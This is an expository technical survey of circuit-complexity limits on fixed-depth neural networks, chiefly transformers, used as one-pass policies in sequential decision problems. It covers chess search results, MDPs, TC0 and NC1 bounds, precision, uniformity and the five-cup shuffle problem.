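# Circuit-complexity limits on fixed-depth networks in sequential decision problems

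## Networks, decision problems and circuits: the background

Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that measures a computation by the number of logic gates it needs and by the length of the longest chain of gates in which each needs the previous one's output. Researchers use it to determine what a neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute. Some of the limits they have found concern sequential decision problems, in which each choice changes the situation for the next. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a bounded number of sequential steps each time it picks an action, and for certain families of decision problems that is too few, however the network is trained. Most of these results depend on conjectures about circuits that specialists believe but nobody has proved.

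A chess program can run its network once on the current position and play the move that gets the highest probability. It can also search, following possible moves and replies several turns deep and running the network on the resulting positions before choosing. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered both versions of two programs in one tournament, with 400 games for each pair of players. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, reached an Elo rating of 1777 using its policy network alone. It reached 2470 with 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the most promising continuations. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero rated 2292 without search and 2858 with search. By the standard Elo formula, that 566-point difference corresponds to an expected score of about 96 per cent for the version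 with search against the version without it.

Search accounts for only part of that gap. The searching versions also use a second network, which scores positions instead of proposing moves. With this value network alone, AlphaZero rated 1992 and Leela 2418. Choosing a move this way requires scoring the position after each legal move, but these evaluations are independent and could all run in parallel.

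Not every mistake a searchless network makes comes from a shortage of steps. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested a fifteen-layer Leela network without search on puzzles with a forced mate. It solved 99.6 per cent of the mates in one and 70.7 per cent of the mates in five. A limit on serial work would produce this decline, though longer mates may simply be harder to learn. In one position the network gave a mate in one a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. This looks like a fault in the trained weights, because verifying a mate in one takes very few steps and the mating move's probability rose to 91.7 per cent when Lin and colleagues removed a seemingly irrelevant pawn. Adding layers does not always improve accuracy either. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding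 the number of parameters constant, and puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7 per cent at two layers to 81.3 at sixteen, then fell to 79.5 at thirty-two.

Ratings and puzzles therefore cannot show whether a one-pass player falls short because of its training or its depth. Answering that question requires exact definitions of the decision problem and the computation.

### Decision problems, policies and values

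A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) and rewards r(s,a). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A chess diagram alone does not quite meet this condition, because the rule that a threefold repetition is a draw depends on earlier positions.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its value at a state is the total reward one can expect from there on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other earns more. The value function V, for the optimal policy, satisfies the Bellman equation:

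V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

The sum runs over all possible next states s'. The expression in brackets is Q(s,a), the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and the best action is the one with the largest Q. Some papers use a fixed number of steps instead of a discount. For instance, *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) adds up undiscounted rewards over H steps and uses a separate value function for each step.

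A simple example has two states, A and B, with γ = 0.8. The only action in B gives a reward of 3 and keeps the agent in B, so V(B) = 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or try to move to B for a reward of 0. The move succeeds with probability 0.5; otherwise the agent remains in A. If moving is best, V(A) = 0.8 × (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × V(A)), which gives V(A) = 10. Staying once and acting optimally afterwards is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, which is less than 10, so moving is best.

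Value iteration gives the same result step by step, by starting with both values at zero and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. In the first round, staying is worth 1 and moving is worth 0. In the second, staying is still better, at 1.8 against 1.6. Moving becomes better in the third round, at 2.88 against 2.44, so choosing the right action here requires looking three steps ahead.

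A program that plans at the moment of decision is searching. A one-pass policy is a trained network that outputs an action after a single forward pass, which runs each layer once from input to output, with no search and no written reasoning. It is also called an amortized policy, because the planning computation is done in advance, during training. Such a network need not follow value iteration round by round. It may have learned a shortcut, and the difficulty is in showing that for some problems no shortcut exists.

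### Circuits and growing inputs

A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, of input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. For example, seven two-input AND gates can test whether eight bits are all 1. The circuit has depth 7 if the gates form a chain, but depth 3 if they are arranged like a knockout tournament. Size measures the total work, and depth measures how long the work takes with unlimited processors running in parallel.

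A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so for problems with inputs of every length, theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. For a single fixed n, a depth limit of 3 or more rules out nothing, because a lookup table of depth 3 can correctly answer any yes/no question about n bits. The table has one AND gate for each input string whose answer is yes, wired (with NOT gates where needed) to output 1 on that string alone, and a single OR gate that combines the AND gates' outputs. This circuit needs up to 2^n AND gates, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

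Neural networks can also get around a limit on depth if their width is unbounded. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a three-layer network of unbounded width can approximate any continuous function, but loses this power when its width may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. Results on depth therefore always come with a limit on size, which in this field is nearly always polynomial.

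Circuit-complexity limits concern problems that grow, such as games on n × n boards. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a constant-depth lookup table of enormous size could play it perfectly, and these limits don't rule out a perfect one-pass player on the 8 × 8 board. Real networks are far too small to hold such a table, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues had appeared in training. Results for growing boards are therefore still a guide to ordinary chess, though applying them this way is a matter of judgement.

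If a problem lies outside a circuit class, every circuit family in that class gives a wrong answer on at least one input at infinitely many input lengths. If a family failed at only finitely many lengths, small lookup tables could correct it, and the problem would be in the class. The errors may still be rare, or confined to inputs that don't occur in practice.

A circuit family can also be required to be uniform, meaning that one simple program can print the circuit for any n, usually within an amount of memory proportional to log n. Without this condition, a family of trivial circuits can solve a problem that no program can solve. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, the nth circuit can ignore its input and output 1 exactly when the nth program eventually halts. One network with fixed weights that handles inputs of every length corresponds roughly to a uniform family, while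 training a new, larger network for each problem size is closer to the non-uniform case. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) consider only uniform circuits in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, whereas the classes in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) are non-uniform unless marked otherwise.

### The classes

Nine classes recur in work on this subject. In their uniform versions, each contains all those above it in the table.

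| Class | What it allows | An everyday problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two long numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether a motion has won a vote among n members |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, polynomial size, two-input gates | Saying which of five cups hides the ball after n shuffles |
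| L | Memory proportional to log n | Following a trail of forwarding addresses to see whether a letter reaches a given office |
| NL | The same memory, for a machine that may guess and counts as succeeding if some run of guesses succeeds | Deciding whether any route joins two addresses in a town of one-way streets |
| NC | Depth a power of log n, polynomial size | Deciding whether n linear equations have a solution |
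| P | Polynomial time | Finding the cheapest diet that meets n nutritional requirements |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Drawing up an exam timetable without clashes |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Deciding who can force a win in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, when the board is n × n |

TC0 is the most relevant class for networks because it contains standard fixed-depth transformers. The cup game is in TC0 with four cups, but adding a fifth makes it one of the hardest problems in NC1. The obvious good method for five cups combines the shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log n rounds for n shuffles. According to Liu and colleagues, solving it in a constant number of rounds by memorization would take a table with 120^n entries, because five cups can be ordered in 120 ways.

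NC is the usual formal definition of problems that parallelize well. These problems can be solved in time bounded by a power of log n with polynomially many processors, and problems outside NC are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues call the same class TC. NC and TC are equal because a majority gate can be replaced by a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates, which changes only the exponent of the logarithm in the depth bound.

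### Reductions and the circuit value problem

Most proofs that a problem is hard compare it with another problem by a reduction, an easily computed function that turns every instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. Anyone who can solve Y can then solve X. "Easily computed" usually means computable in logarithmic memory. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

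If any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be too, because logarithmic-space reductions can be computed in NC. A P-complete problem, such as planning in an MDP given as a full table, is therefore outside NC unless NC = P. This argument does not carry over directly to TC0, because a logarithmic-space reduction may be too hard for TC0 to compute. Without an easier reduction, putting a P-complete problem in TC0 would show only that L = P. Concluding that TC0 = P requires a reduction that constant-depth circuits can compute. The classic P-complete problems have such reductions, but it is worth checking that a newly constructed decision problem does too. In practice the conclusion hardly changes, because almost nobody believes L = P either.

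The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem: given a description of a circuit and the bits on its input wires, what does the last gate output? Suppose the inputs are x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, and the gates are

- g1 = x1 AND x2
- g2 = x2 OR x3
- g3 = NOT g1
- g4 = g2 AND g3
- g5 = g4 AND x1

Evaluating the gates in order gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the answer is 1. If x2 changes to 1, the gates give 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the answer is 0. Gates g1 and g2 need only the inputs, so they can be evaluated in the same round. Gates g3, g4 and g5 must then be evaluated one after another, so the five gates take four rounds. A circuit of n gates in a single chain takes n rounds this way.

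The five-gate circuit is an input to the problem. A separate circuit solves the problem, and it must be shallow and give the correct answer for every input of a given length.

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete. Any polynomial-time computation can be unrolled into a circuit with one layer of gates for each time step, where each layer computes the machine's memory from the layer before. A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore speed up every polynomial-time program.

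Liu and colleagues take from this the rule of thumb that a problem is likely to be inherently serial if its natural solution is a long chain of steps, each dependent on the last. The rule is useful for finding candidates, but only a reduction can settle whether a problem is inherently serial. Counting votes one after another, for example, is also a long chain in which each total depends on the last, yet majority is in TC0.

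### What is proved and what is conjectured

Two proven separations in the table matter here. AC0 is smaller than TC0 because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta recall, no AC0 family computes majority. L is smaller than PSPACE by the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that substantially more memory always allows more problems to be solved. The same theorem separates NC from PSPACE, because NC circuits can be evaluated using memory bounded by a power of log n. A PSPACE-complete decision problem therefore lies outside uniform TC0 and uniform NC, without assuming any conjecture.

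Since L differs from PSPACE, at least one of the inclusions between them in the table is strict, but nobody knows which. TC0 ≠ NC1 and NC ≠ P are both conjectures. Either would imply TC0 ≠ P, which could hold even if both failed. An argument that needs only TC0 ≠ P therefore relies on a weaker assumption than one that needs NC ≠ P. Its conclusion is also weaker, because it rules out solving the problem in constant depth but not in depth log n.

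*Quantum precomputation* (2025) dates the question of whether NC equals P to 1981 and reports that lower bounds on depth have stayed at about 3 log n for over thirty years, although some problems in P are expected to need depth that is a power of n. Some cryptographic schemes already depend on functions that resist parallel speed-up. For constant depth, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that no strong lower bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three, and that proving some explicit function needs more than polynomial size in TC0 remains a central open problem. The hierarchy theorem does not cover non-uniform families, so it leaves open whether non-uniform TC0 circuits could solve even PSPACE-complete problems.

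Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Software has checked the formal version of Anthropic's proof, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's documentation as saying that no human mathematician has checked it. The conjecture concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. A proof of it does not settle whether P equals NP, and does not by itself separate TC0 from NC1 or NC from P.

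### The order of work

To judge whether a one-pass policy must fail at a given task, we first identify the circuit class that contains the network, given its layers, its numerical precision and how its width grows. We then assess the difficulty of the decision problem, which depends heavily on whether the network receives the environment as a full table of states or as a compact set of rules. If the problem is hard for the network's class, we have to check whether the difficulty lies in choosing the best action or only in computing V(s), because a policy only has to output the action. In the two-state example, it is enough to establish that moving is better than staying, without computing the values 10 and 9.

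A wrong action also reduces the reward, perhaps only slightly. Staying once in state A loses 1 out of 10, while a policy that stays every time loses 5. Where the loss matters, one can calculate how much more serial computation the network would need to remove the limit, and provide it through written reasoning, repeated layers or search. The last step is to test trained policies on instances of growing size, to see whether the shortfall appears where the theory predicts.

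## Placing the network in a circuit class

A transformer, the architecture of current language models and many chess networks, reads its input as a sequence of n tokens, such as words or the squares of a board. It represents each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer updates all the vectors in two stages. First, attention heads score how relevant each token is to each other token and average the vectors with weights that depend on the scores. A small feedforward network then combines each token's averages with its old vector. Each stage processes all n tokens in parallel, so a longer input requires more parallel computation but no additional sequential steps.

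Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, where n is the input length. The proof converts the network into a circuit one layer at a time and does not rely on any conjecture.

### From layers to gates

The proof assumes that each token's vector fits into c log n bits, for some constant c. That is enough to store the token's own position and pointers to a few others, but not the whole input.

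This assumption makes most of a layer easy to compute, because a function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs. A depth-3 lookup table for such a function therefore needs one OR gate for each output bit and about n^c AND gates, which is polynomial in n. With 1,024 tokens and c = 2, that is about a million AND gates. The same construction works for multiplication, division, exponentials and anything else the network computes from a few vectors.

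The input to a sum over all n tokens is too long for a table. Merrill and Sabharwal store each number in the form m × 2^e. Because e has few bits, shifting turns every number into an integer with polynomially many bits. TC0 allows threshold gates, which test whether at least k of their inputs are 1, because majority gates can simulate them. Threshold gates can add n such integers exactly in constant depth, and the circuit then rounds the total to c log n bits. Let d⊕ be the depth of the whole addition circuit.

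One layer then takes five steps:

1. Score every pair of tokens (depth 3).
2. Add up each token's n scores (depth d⊕).
3. Divide each score by that total and multiply the matching vector by the result (depth 3).
4. Add the n weighted vectors (depth d⊕).
5. Combine the results of all heads with the token's old vector (depth 3).

These add up to 9 + 2d⊕. Turning the tokens into their first vectors takes another 3, so a transformer with d layers has a threshold circuit of depth

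3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d

Merrill and Sabharwal do not give a value for d⊕. If it were 5, a fifteen-layer network like the one Lin and colleagues tested would have depth 3 + 19 × 15 = 288. The depth would be the same for 64 tokens as for 64 million, and only the number of gates would grow.

That number grows fast because Step 3 reads a score, a total and a vector, together 3c log n bits, for each of n² pairs of tokens. With c = 2, this is about n^8 gates per head. Real vectors hold thousands of numbers, so c would be in the thousands and the tables would be impractically large. A circuit that handled each multiplication separately would be far smaller and somewhat deeper. The formula therefore proves that the depth is constant, but it does not estimate the serial depth of a real model.

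The circuits can also be uniform. A program can print them by going through the possible inputs of each table and computing the function's value on each. Memory proportional to log n is enough if the network's basic operations are ordinary arithmetic on short numbers.

The theorem covers a choice among several actions as well as yes/no answers, so it applies directly to one-pass policies. It does not cover a network that reads back its own output, as in chain of thought. If TC0 ≠ P, no log-precision transformer can correctly solve every instance of a P-complete problem, such as deciding whether a set of facts and if-then rules is consistent. Merrill and Sabharwal also list solving linear equations among the problems these transformers cannot solve, but that problem is in NC, and the P-complete problem is solving linear inequalities.

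### Attention and precision

Theorists distinguish three kinds of attention. With unique hard attention, each token copies the vector of the single token with the highest score. With averaging hard attention, each token takes the mean of the vectors of all tokens that tie for the highest score. Softmax attention, the only one of the three widely used in practice, gives every token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score.

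Kolaitis and Sengupta credit Hao, Angluin and Frank with showing that transformers with unique hard attention can solve only problems in AC0, whatever the precision of their rational numbers. Higher precision doesn't help because each vector can take only polynomially many values, however many bits it has. With one head, each layer combines a token's vector with one other, so after three layers a vector depends on at most eight input tokens and their positions. A label of O(log n) bits can therefore stand for the vector, and AND and OR gates can find the highest of n scores by comparing every pair.

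Averaging lets the network compute functions outside AC0. If all scores are equal and each vector holds one input bit, the average is the fraction of 1s, and the feedforward stage can compute majority by comparing that fraction with one half. No AC0 circuit family can compute majority.

Softmax attention can compute the same average if its numbers are precise enough to represent a weight of 1/n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, show that a head with p-bit numbers can give non-zero weight to at most 2^(2^p) tokens. With constant precision, equal weights over a long enough input all round to zero, and transformers of this kind stay within AC0. The input length at which the weights round to zero depends on the number format. Equal attention can cover up to 2^26 tokens (about 67 million) with ordinary 16-bit numbers, 2^134 (about 10^40) with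 bfloat16, and only 2,048 with an 8-bit format. Log precision is therefore the more realistic assumption for 16-bit models at practical input lengths, even though the hardware's precision is constant.

Transformers can use more precise numbers and still stay in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's lookup tables would be exponentially large for numbers with n bits or more, so Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, replaces them with TC0 circuits for long arithmetic, including division and the product of n numbers, and computes exponentials from the first terms of their series. Addition also needs a new method, because exponents can be so large that the numbers no longer fit into integers of polynomial length. Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude and adds each block exactly. Only the two largest block totals can affect the rounded result.

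Using these circuits, Chiang proves that softmax transformers remain in TC0 with polynomially many bits of precision. Averaging transformers with rational weights and no layer normalization (which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread) remain in TC0 even with exact arithmetic. Each layer may multiply the length of the numbers by about n, but the length stays polynomial because the number of layers is fixed. For softmax transformers that compute with exact real numbers, Chiang's proof requires the output always to differ from the threshold between yes and no by at least 2^(−q(n)), for some polynomial q. Only a network whose yes and no outputs lie closer together than that could fall outside TC0, and no physical computer could distinguish those outputs.

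Chiang's circuits also satisfy a stricter form of uniformity, in which a program can determine any detail of the wiring in time proportional to log n. He concedes that nobody would compute with such precision, but the result rules out a possibility that the earlier theorems left open.

| Attention | Precision | Class | Conditions and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any, with rational numbers | AC0 | Some AC0 problems remain out of reach |
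| Averaging or softmax | Constant | AC0 | Covers all of AC0 if the width may grow polynomially |
| Averaging or softmax | O(log n) bits | TC0 | Covers all of TC0 if the width may grow polynomially |
| Averaging | Exact | TC0 | Rational weights, no layer normalization |
| Softmax | Polynomially many bits | TC0 | Sums rounded once, at the end |
| Softmax | Exact real numbers | TC0 | Output keeps a margin of at least 2^(−q(n)) |

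In their August 2026 survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta find that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC0. It is less clear how much of TC0 an ordinary transformer can reach. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out that attention compares about n² pairs of tokens, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. Transformers are therefore unlikely to match TC0 exactly unless they get extra room, for instance from blank tokens.

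The upper bound has an equivalent statement in FO(M), a logic with quantifiers for "some position", "every position" and "at least half of the positions" in the input. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for every log-precision transformer with fixed weights, there is an FO(M) sentence that is true of exactly the inputs the transformer accepts. For example, an FO(M) sentence can define the inputs that consist of a run of a's followed by equally many b's by requiring that at least half the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a.

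### One network for all sizes, or one for each size

A transformer can run on inputs of any length with the same weights. The theorems place such a network in uniform TC0 when its precision is allowed to grow with log n. Svete and colleagues note that distinguishing n positions takes log n bits per token, so either the precision or the width of the vectors has to increase as n grows.

If the width grows, each input length n has its own network. The family stays in uniform TC0 if a simple program can write out the network for every n. Otherwise, only the non-uniform bound holds. Suppose a researcher trains a separate policy, with its own weights, for each board size (5 × 5, 7 × 7 and so on). If choosing the best move is PSPACE-complete, a single fixed network must fail on some boards. The separately trained policies might not, because the space hierarchy theorem does not cover non-uniform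 families.

The extra power comes from information stored in the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a fixed transformer that reads a threshold circuit of depth d as part of its input and evaluates it in 2d layers. If someone supplies the right circuit for each input length n, this transformer can solve every problem in non-uniform TC0, including some that no program can solve. Weights chosen separately for each n could carry the same information.

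Real training is a program, which limits the weights it can produce. If one deterministic training procedure produces the network for size n in time polynomial in n, then training followed by a forward pass is a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a family of networks cannot solve a PSPACE-complete problem unless P = PSPACE. P ≠ PSPACE is unproven, but hardly anyone doubts it. This argument does not rule out solving P-complete problems. Ruling that out requires assuming that non-uniform TC0 does not contain P.

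### Other architectures

A feedforward network without attention computes weighted sums, each followed by a simple function such as max(0, x). Liu and colleagues place such networks in TC0 when they have constant depth, polynomial width and limited precision. The converse also holds, because a single unit can act as a majority gate. Each feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem that grows requires a family of networks, one for each input size, and the non-uniform bound is the safe one to use. Convolutional networks, common in board-game programs, are feedforward networks that reuse the same weights at every square. The same bound applies to them, and the uniform version applies if one set of weights serves all board sizes.

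Recurrent networks read the input one token at a time and update a state after each. They can go beyond TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1: a recurrent network can follow the ball in the five-cup game by storing the table of possible shuffles in its weights and looking up one shuffle per step. Linear state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry a state from token to token, but they restrict the update so that it can run in parallel. In the simplest case the new state is h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t, where a_t and b_t depend only on the current token. Starting from zero, three steps give

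h_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1 + a_3 b_2 + b_3

Every term is a product of known numbers, and TC0 circuits can compute the products and add them. According to Liu and colleagues, the main families of state-space models proposed so far all stay within TC0. They do so only because the update is restricted. If a_t could be any 5 × 5 matrix that permutes the cups, the same linear rule would track the ball, so one has to check the update rule of each new model.

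Diffusion models look more serial. They start from random noise and refine it into an answer over T denoising steps, running a backbone network at each step. The backbone learns the score, which is the direction in which a noisy answer becomes more probable. Liu and colleagues prove that if the backbone is in TC0 then, under certain conditions, any task the diffusion model solves is in non-uniform TC0. The central condition is

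c [ (D/T)(log T)³ + E √(log T) ] ≤ 1/2 − δ

Here c is a universal constant, D is the dimension of the set of solutions (measured at a finite resolution), and E is the backbone's average error in predicting the score. The same T, the same bound on E and the same δ > 0 must work for every input length. The average size of a solution vector must stay below a fixed power of T, the answer must always occupy the same positions, and reading it off must take only constant computation.

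The left side of the inequality bounds the difference between the distribution of the model's answers after T steps and the true distribution of solutions. If the condition holds, T steps give the right answer with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Because T doesn't grow with n, these steps only multiply the depth by a constant. To remove the randomness, the proof takes a majority vote over many copies with different noise. For example, if each copy is wrong with probability at most 0.4, 35n copies make the chance of a wrong vote on a given n-bit input less than 1 in 2^n. Some fixed choice of noise must then work for all 2^n inputs. The result is non-uniform because the proof does not show how to find this choice efficiently.

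The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its requirement that the score be accurate. A simple calculation, separate from the proof, shows this for a task with one correct answer x₀. Adding noise of variance σ² produces a point x, and the exact score at x is (√(1 − σ²) x₀ − x)/σ². This equation can be solved for x₀ given x and the score, so a backbone that predicts the score perfectly has computed the answer in a single pass. A TC0 backbone therefore cannot meet the accuracy condition for an inherently serial task.

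This leaves open what an inaccurate model might compute over many steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained for a purpose other than predicting scores could in principle use the denoising steps to perform any computation. The theorem also does not apply when the dimension of the solutions grows with n. Their broader claim that diffusion models cannot solve inherently serial problems holds only within these limits.

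### Lower bounds that need no conjecture

Membership in TC0 excludes P-complete problems only if the conjecture TC0 ≠ P is true. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu have proved a different kind of limit without relying on a conjecture. It applies to decoders, the transformers behind most language models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, calls it the first unconditional lower bound for decoders with several layers.

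The task is a version of function composition. The input contains tables for k functions and a starting value i, and the network must output f_k(…f_2(f_1(i))…). According to *Indexing* (2026), Chen, Peng and Wu showed that decoders, which attend only to earlier tokens, need k layers for this if their parameter count and precision grow more slowly than every fixed power of n. If the network can also attend to later tokens, O(log k) layers are enough.

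The result shows that depth matters, but the task is still in TC0 for any fixed k, because it takes only k lookups and constant-depth circuits can solve it. The theorem also does not rule out decoders whose width is a sufficiently large power of n, which the TC0 results allow. It does not cover unrestricted attention, and *Indexing* lists infinite precision as an open problem for transformers with several layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that unrestricted attention is hard to handle because lower bounds for it would imply lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, where the standard proof techniques fail.

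The guarantee may also apply only at enormous input lengths. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the method to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which requires less computation. Let w be the product of the number of heads, the vector dimension and the precision. For a model with L − 1 ordinary attention layers, the proof constructs a composition task that the model cannot solve, with inputs of length at most w^(4·16^L). With L = 2 and w = 1,000, this limit is 10^3072 tokens. The model may well fail on much shorter inputs, but this bound does not prove that it does.

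### Common errors

A trained network may have learned much less than the upper bound on its architecture allows. TC0 contains the multiplication and division of long numbers, for example, but a given transformer may have learned neither. The Leela network that ranked a pawn capture above a mate in one had more than enough depth to find the mate. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that if a trained transformer generalizes perfectly to harder instances than those in its training data, this hints that the problem is in TC0. A failure to generalize is weaker evidence that the problem is outside TC0, because poor training would explain it equally well.

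A problem's membership in TC0 does not mean that some choice of weights would solve it. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent transformer.

Mixing assumptions about precision leads people to underestimate or overestimate what a network can compute. A model with 16-bit numbers formally belongs in AC0, but that does not mean it cannot count votes among a thousand members. Some papers prove that transformers can simulate any computer program, but they assume unlimited precision and an unlimited number of steps, so their results do not contradict the TC0 bound for a single pass with finite precision.

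Chiang adds n numbers exactly and then rounds the sum once, while others round after every addition. He warns that such choices can change which problems a transformer can solve. Two theorems about "log-precision softmax transformers" may therefore concern different networks, and a result about one may not apply to the other.

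## Placing the decision problem when the environment is written out in full

A fixed-depth transformer computes only functions in TC0, so it must make mistakes on any decision problem outside TC0. A problem's complexity class depends on what the network receives as input. The easiest inputs to analyse contain the whole log of past events, or a full table of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Even with these inputs, the difficulty ranges from TC0 to P-complete, depending on whether the agent has to work out its current state, plan a route or plan when actions have random outcomes. Planning is harder still when states are hidden or the environment is described compactly.

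### Working out the state from a log

To follow a policy, an agent needs the current state. A chess network that receives the current board already has it, but one that receives only the list of moves has to reconstruct the board. Suppose an agent in the cup game receives a log of n shuffles and earns a reward of 1 for lifting the cup that hides the ball. Choosing the best action is then equivalent to working out from the log which cup hides the ball.

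Tracking the cups takes little memory, since five cups have only 120 arrangements and *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) notes that 7 bits are enough to store one. An agent that updates a stored arrangement after each shuffle computes very little at each step. The task becomes hard when a network with a fixed number of layers receives all n shuffles at once. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues describe the same difficulty in video prediction, where advancing a complete state by one frame takes little computation, but a model that has lost track of a hidden object must replay everything since the object was last visible.

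With arbitrary shuffles of five cups, the problem is NC1-complete. This follows from work by David Barrington, who proved in *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986) that programs which keep track of only five possibilities at a time can compute everything in NC1. The central trick is to represent a bit by whether the cups have moved. Let σ be the shuffle that moves the cups around the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let τ use the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. For two bits x and y, carry out four steps:

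1. If x = 1, apply σ.
2. If y = 1, apply τ.
3. If x = 1, undo σ.
4. If y = 1, undo τ.

If x is 0, the second and fourth steps cancel, and if y is 0, the first and third do. If both bits are 1, the cups that start in places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 end in places 3, 5, 2, 1 and 4. A ball that starts in place 1 therefore ends in place 3 exactly when x AND y is true.

The result is again a single cycle through all five places, so it can serve as σ or τ in a larger computation. Adding a fixed shuffle at the end that undoes the cycle negates a bit, because the cups then move exactly when the bit is 0. Each level of two-input AND gates multiplies the number of shuffles by at most four, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d shuffles. If d is c log₂ n, this bound is n^(2c), which is polynomial.

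The trick fails with four cups because nesting the sequence "do, do, undo, undo" three levels deep returns every cup to its starting place, whatever shuffles one begins with. Mathematicians call a group of permutations solvable if enough nesting always has this effect. Barrington proved in *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC^1* (1989) that combining a sequence of permutations is NC1-complete for every fixed non-solvable group. His reductions are in AC0, so a TC0 solution for five cups would imply TC0 = NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* notes that the problem is also complete for the uniform version of NC1, so the conclusion covers both a single network with fixed weights and a separate network for each length.

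*Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* places five landmarks in five slots and allows them to be shuffled in only two ways, by swapping the first two or rotating all five. Even with just these two shuffles, deciding whether every landmark is back in its original slot is NC1-complete.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) embeds the same problem in chess. The input is a starting board and a list of moves, each given only as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. A black rook and four black queens stand on a8 to e8 in place of the cups. Twelve moves exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, six by Black's pieces and six by the white king, which steps back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap the other pairs, and every shuffle of five objects is a series of swaps. Reconstructing the final board is therefore NC1-complete if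 the rules on draws by repetition are ignored. Standard chess notation also names the moving piece, which may make the task easier, so the classification has to specify the network's exact input format.

### Shortcuts

A network can process many logs without replaying them step by step. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a network a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of events, T. They prove that the pairwise method for five cups works for any system with a fixed, finite set of states, so about log T layers are always enough for such a system. The method merges each pair of events into a small table that lists the resulting state for each starting state.

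For some systems a constant number of layers is enough:

| What the agent tracks | Method | Layers for T events |
|---|---|---|
| A light switch | Count the presses and check whether the total is even | 1 |
| Position in a corridor with a wall at each end | Find the last certain contact with a wall and count net steps since then | 2 |
| Four cups | Split the state into counters and resettable memory cells | A constant |
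| Five cups | Merge the shuffles in pairs | About log T |

In the corridor, the network can use a shortcut instead of a long simulation. Walking into a wall has no effect, so the agent's position is not simply the number of steps right minus the number of steps left. But if the corridor has n squares and this running total rises by n − 1 over some stretch, the agent must have reached the right-hand wall, wherever it started. The network can look for the most recent such rise or fall and add up the steps after it. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the corridor or the log, although the two-layer version needs an extra operation that takes a maximum over many values.

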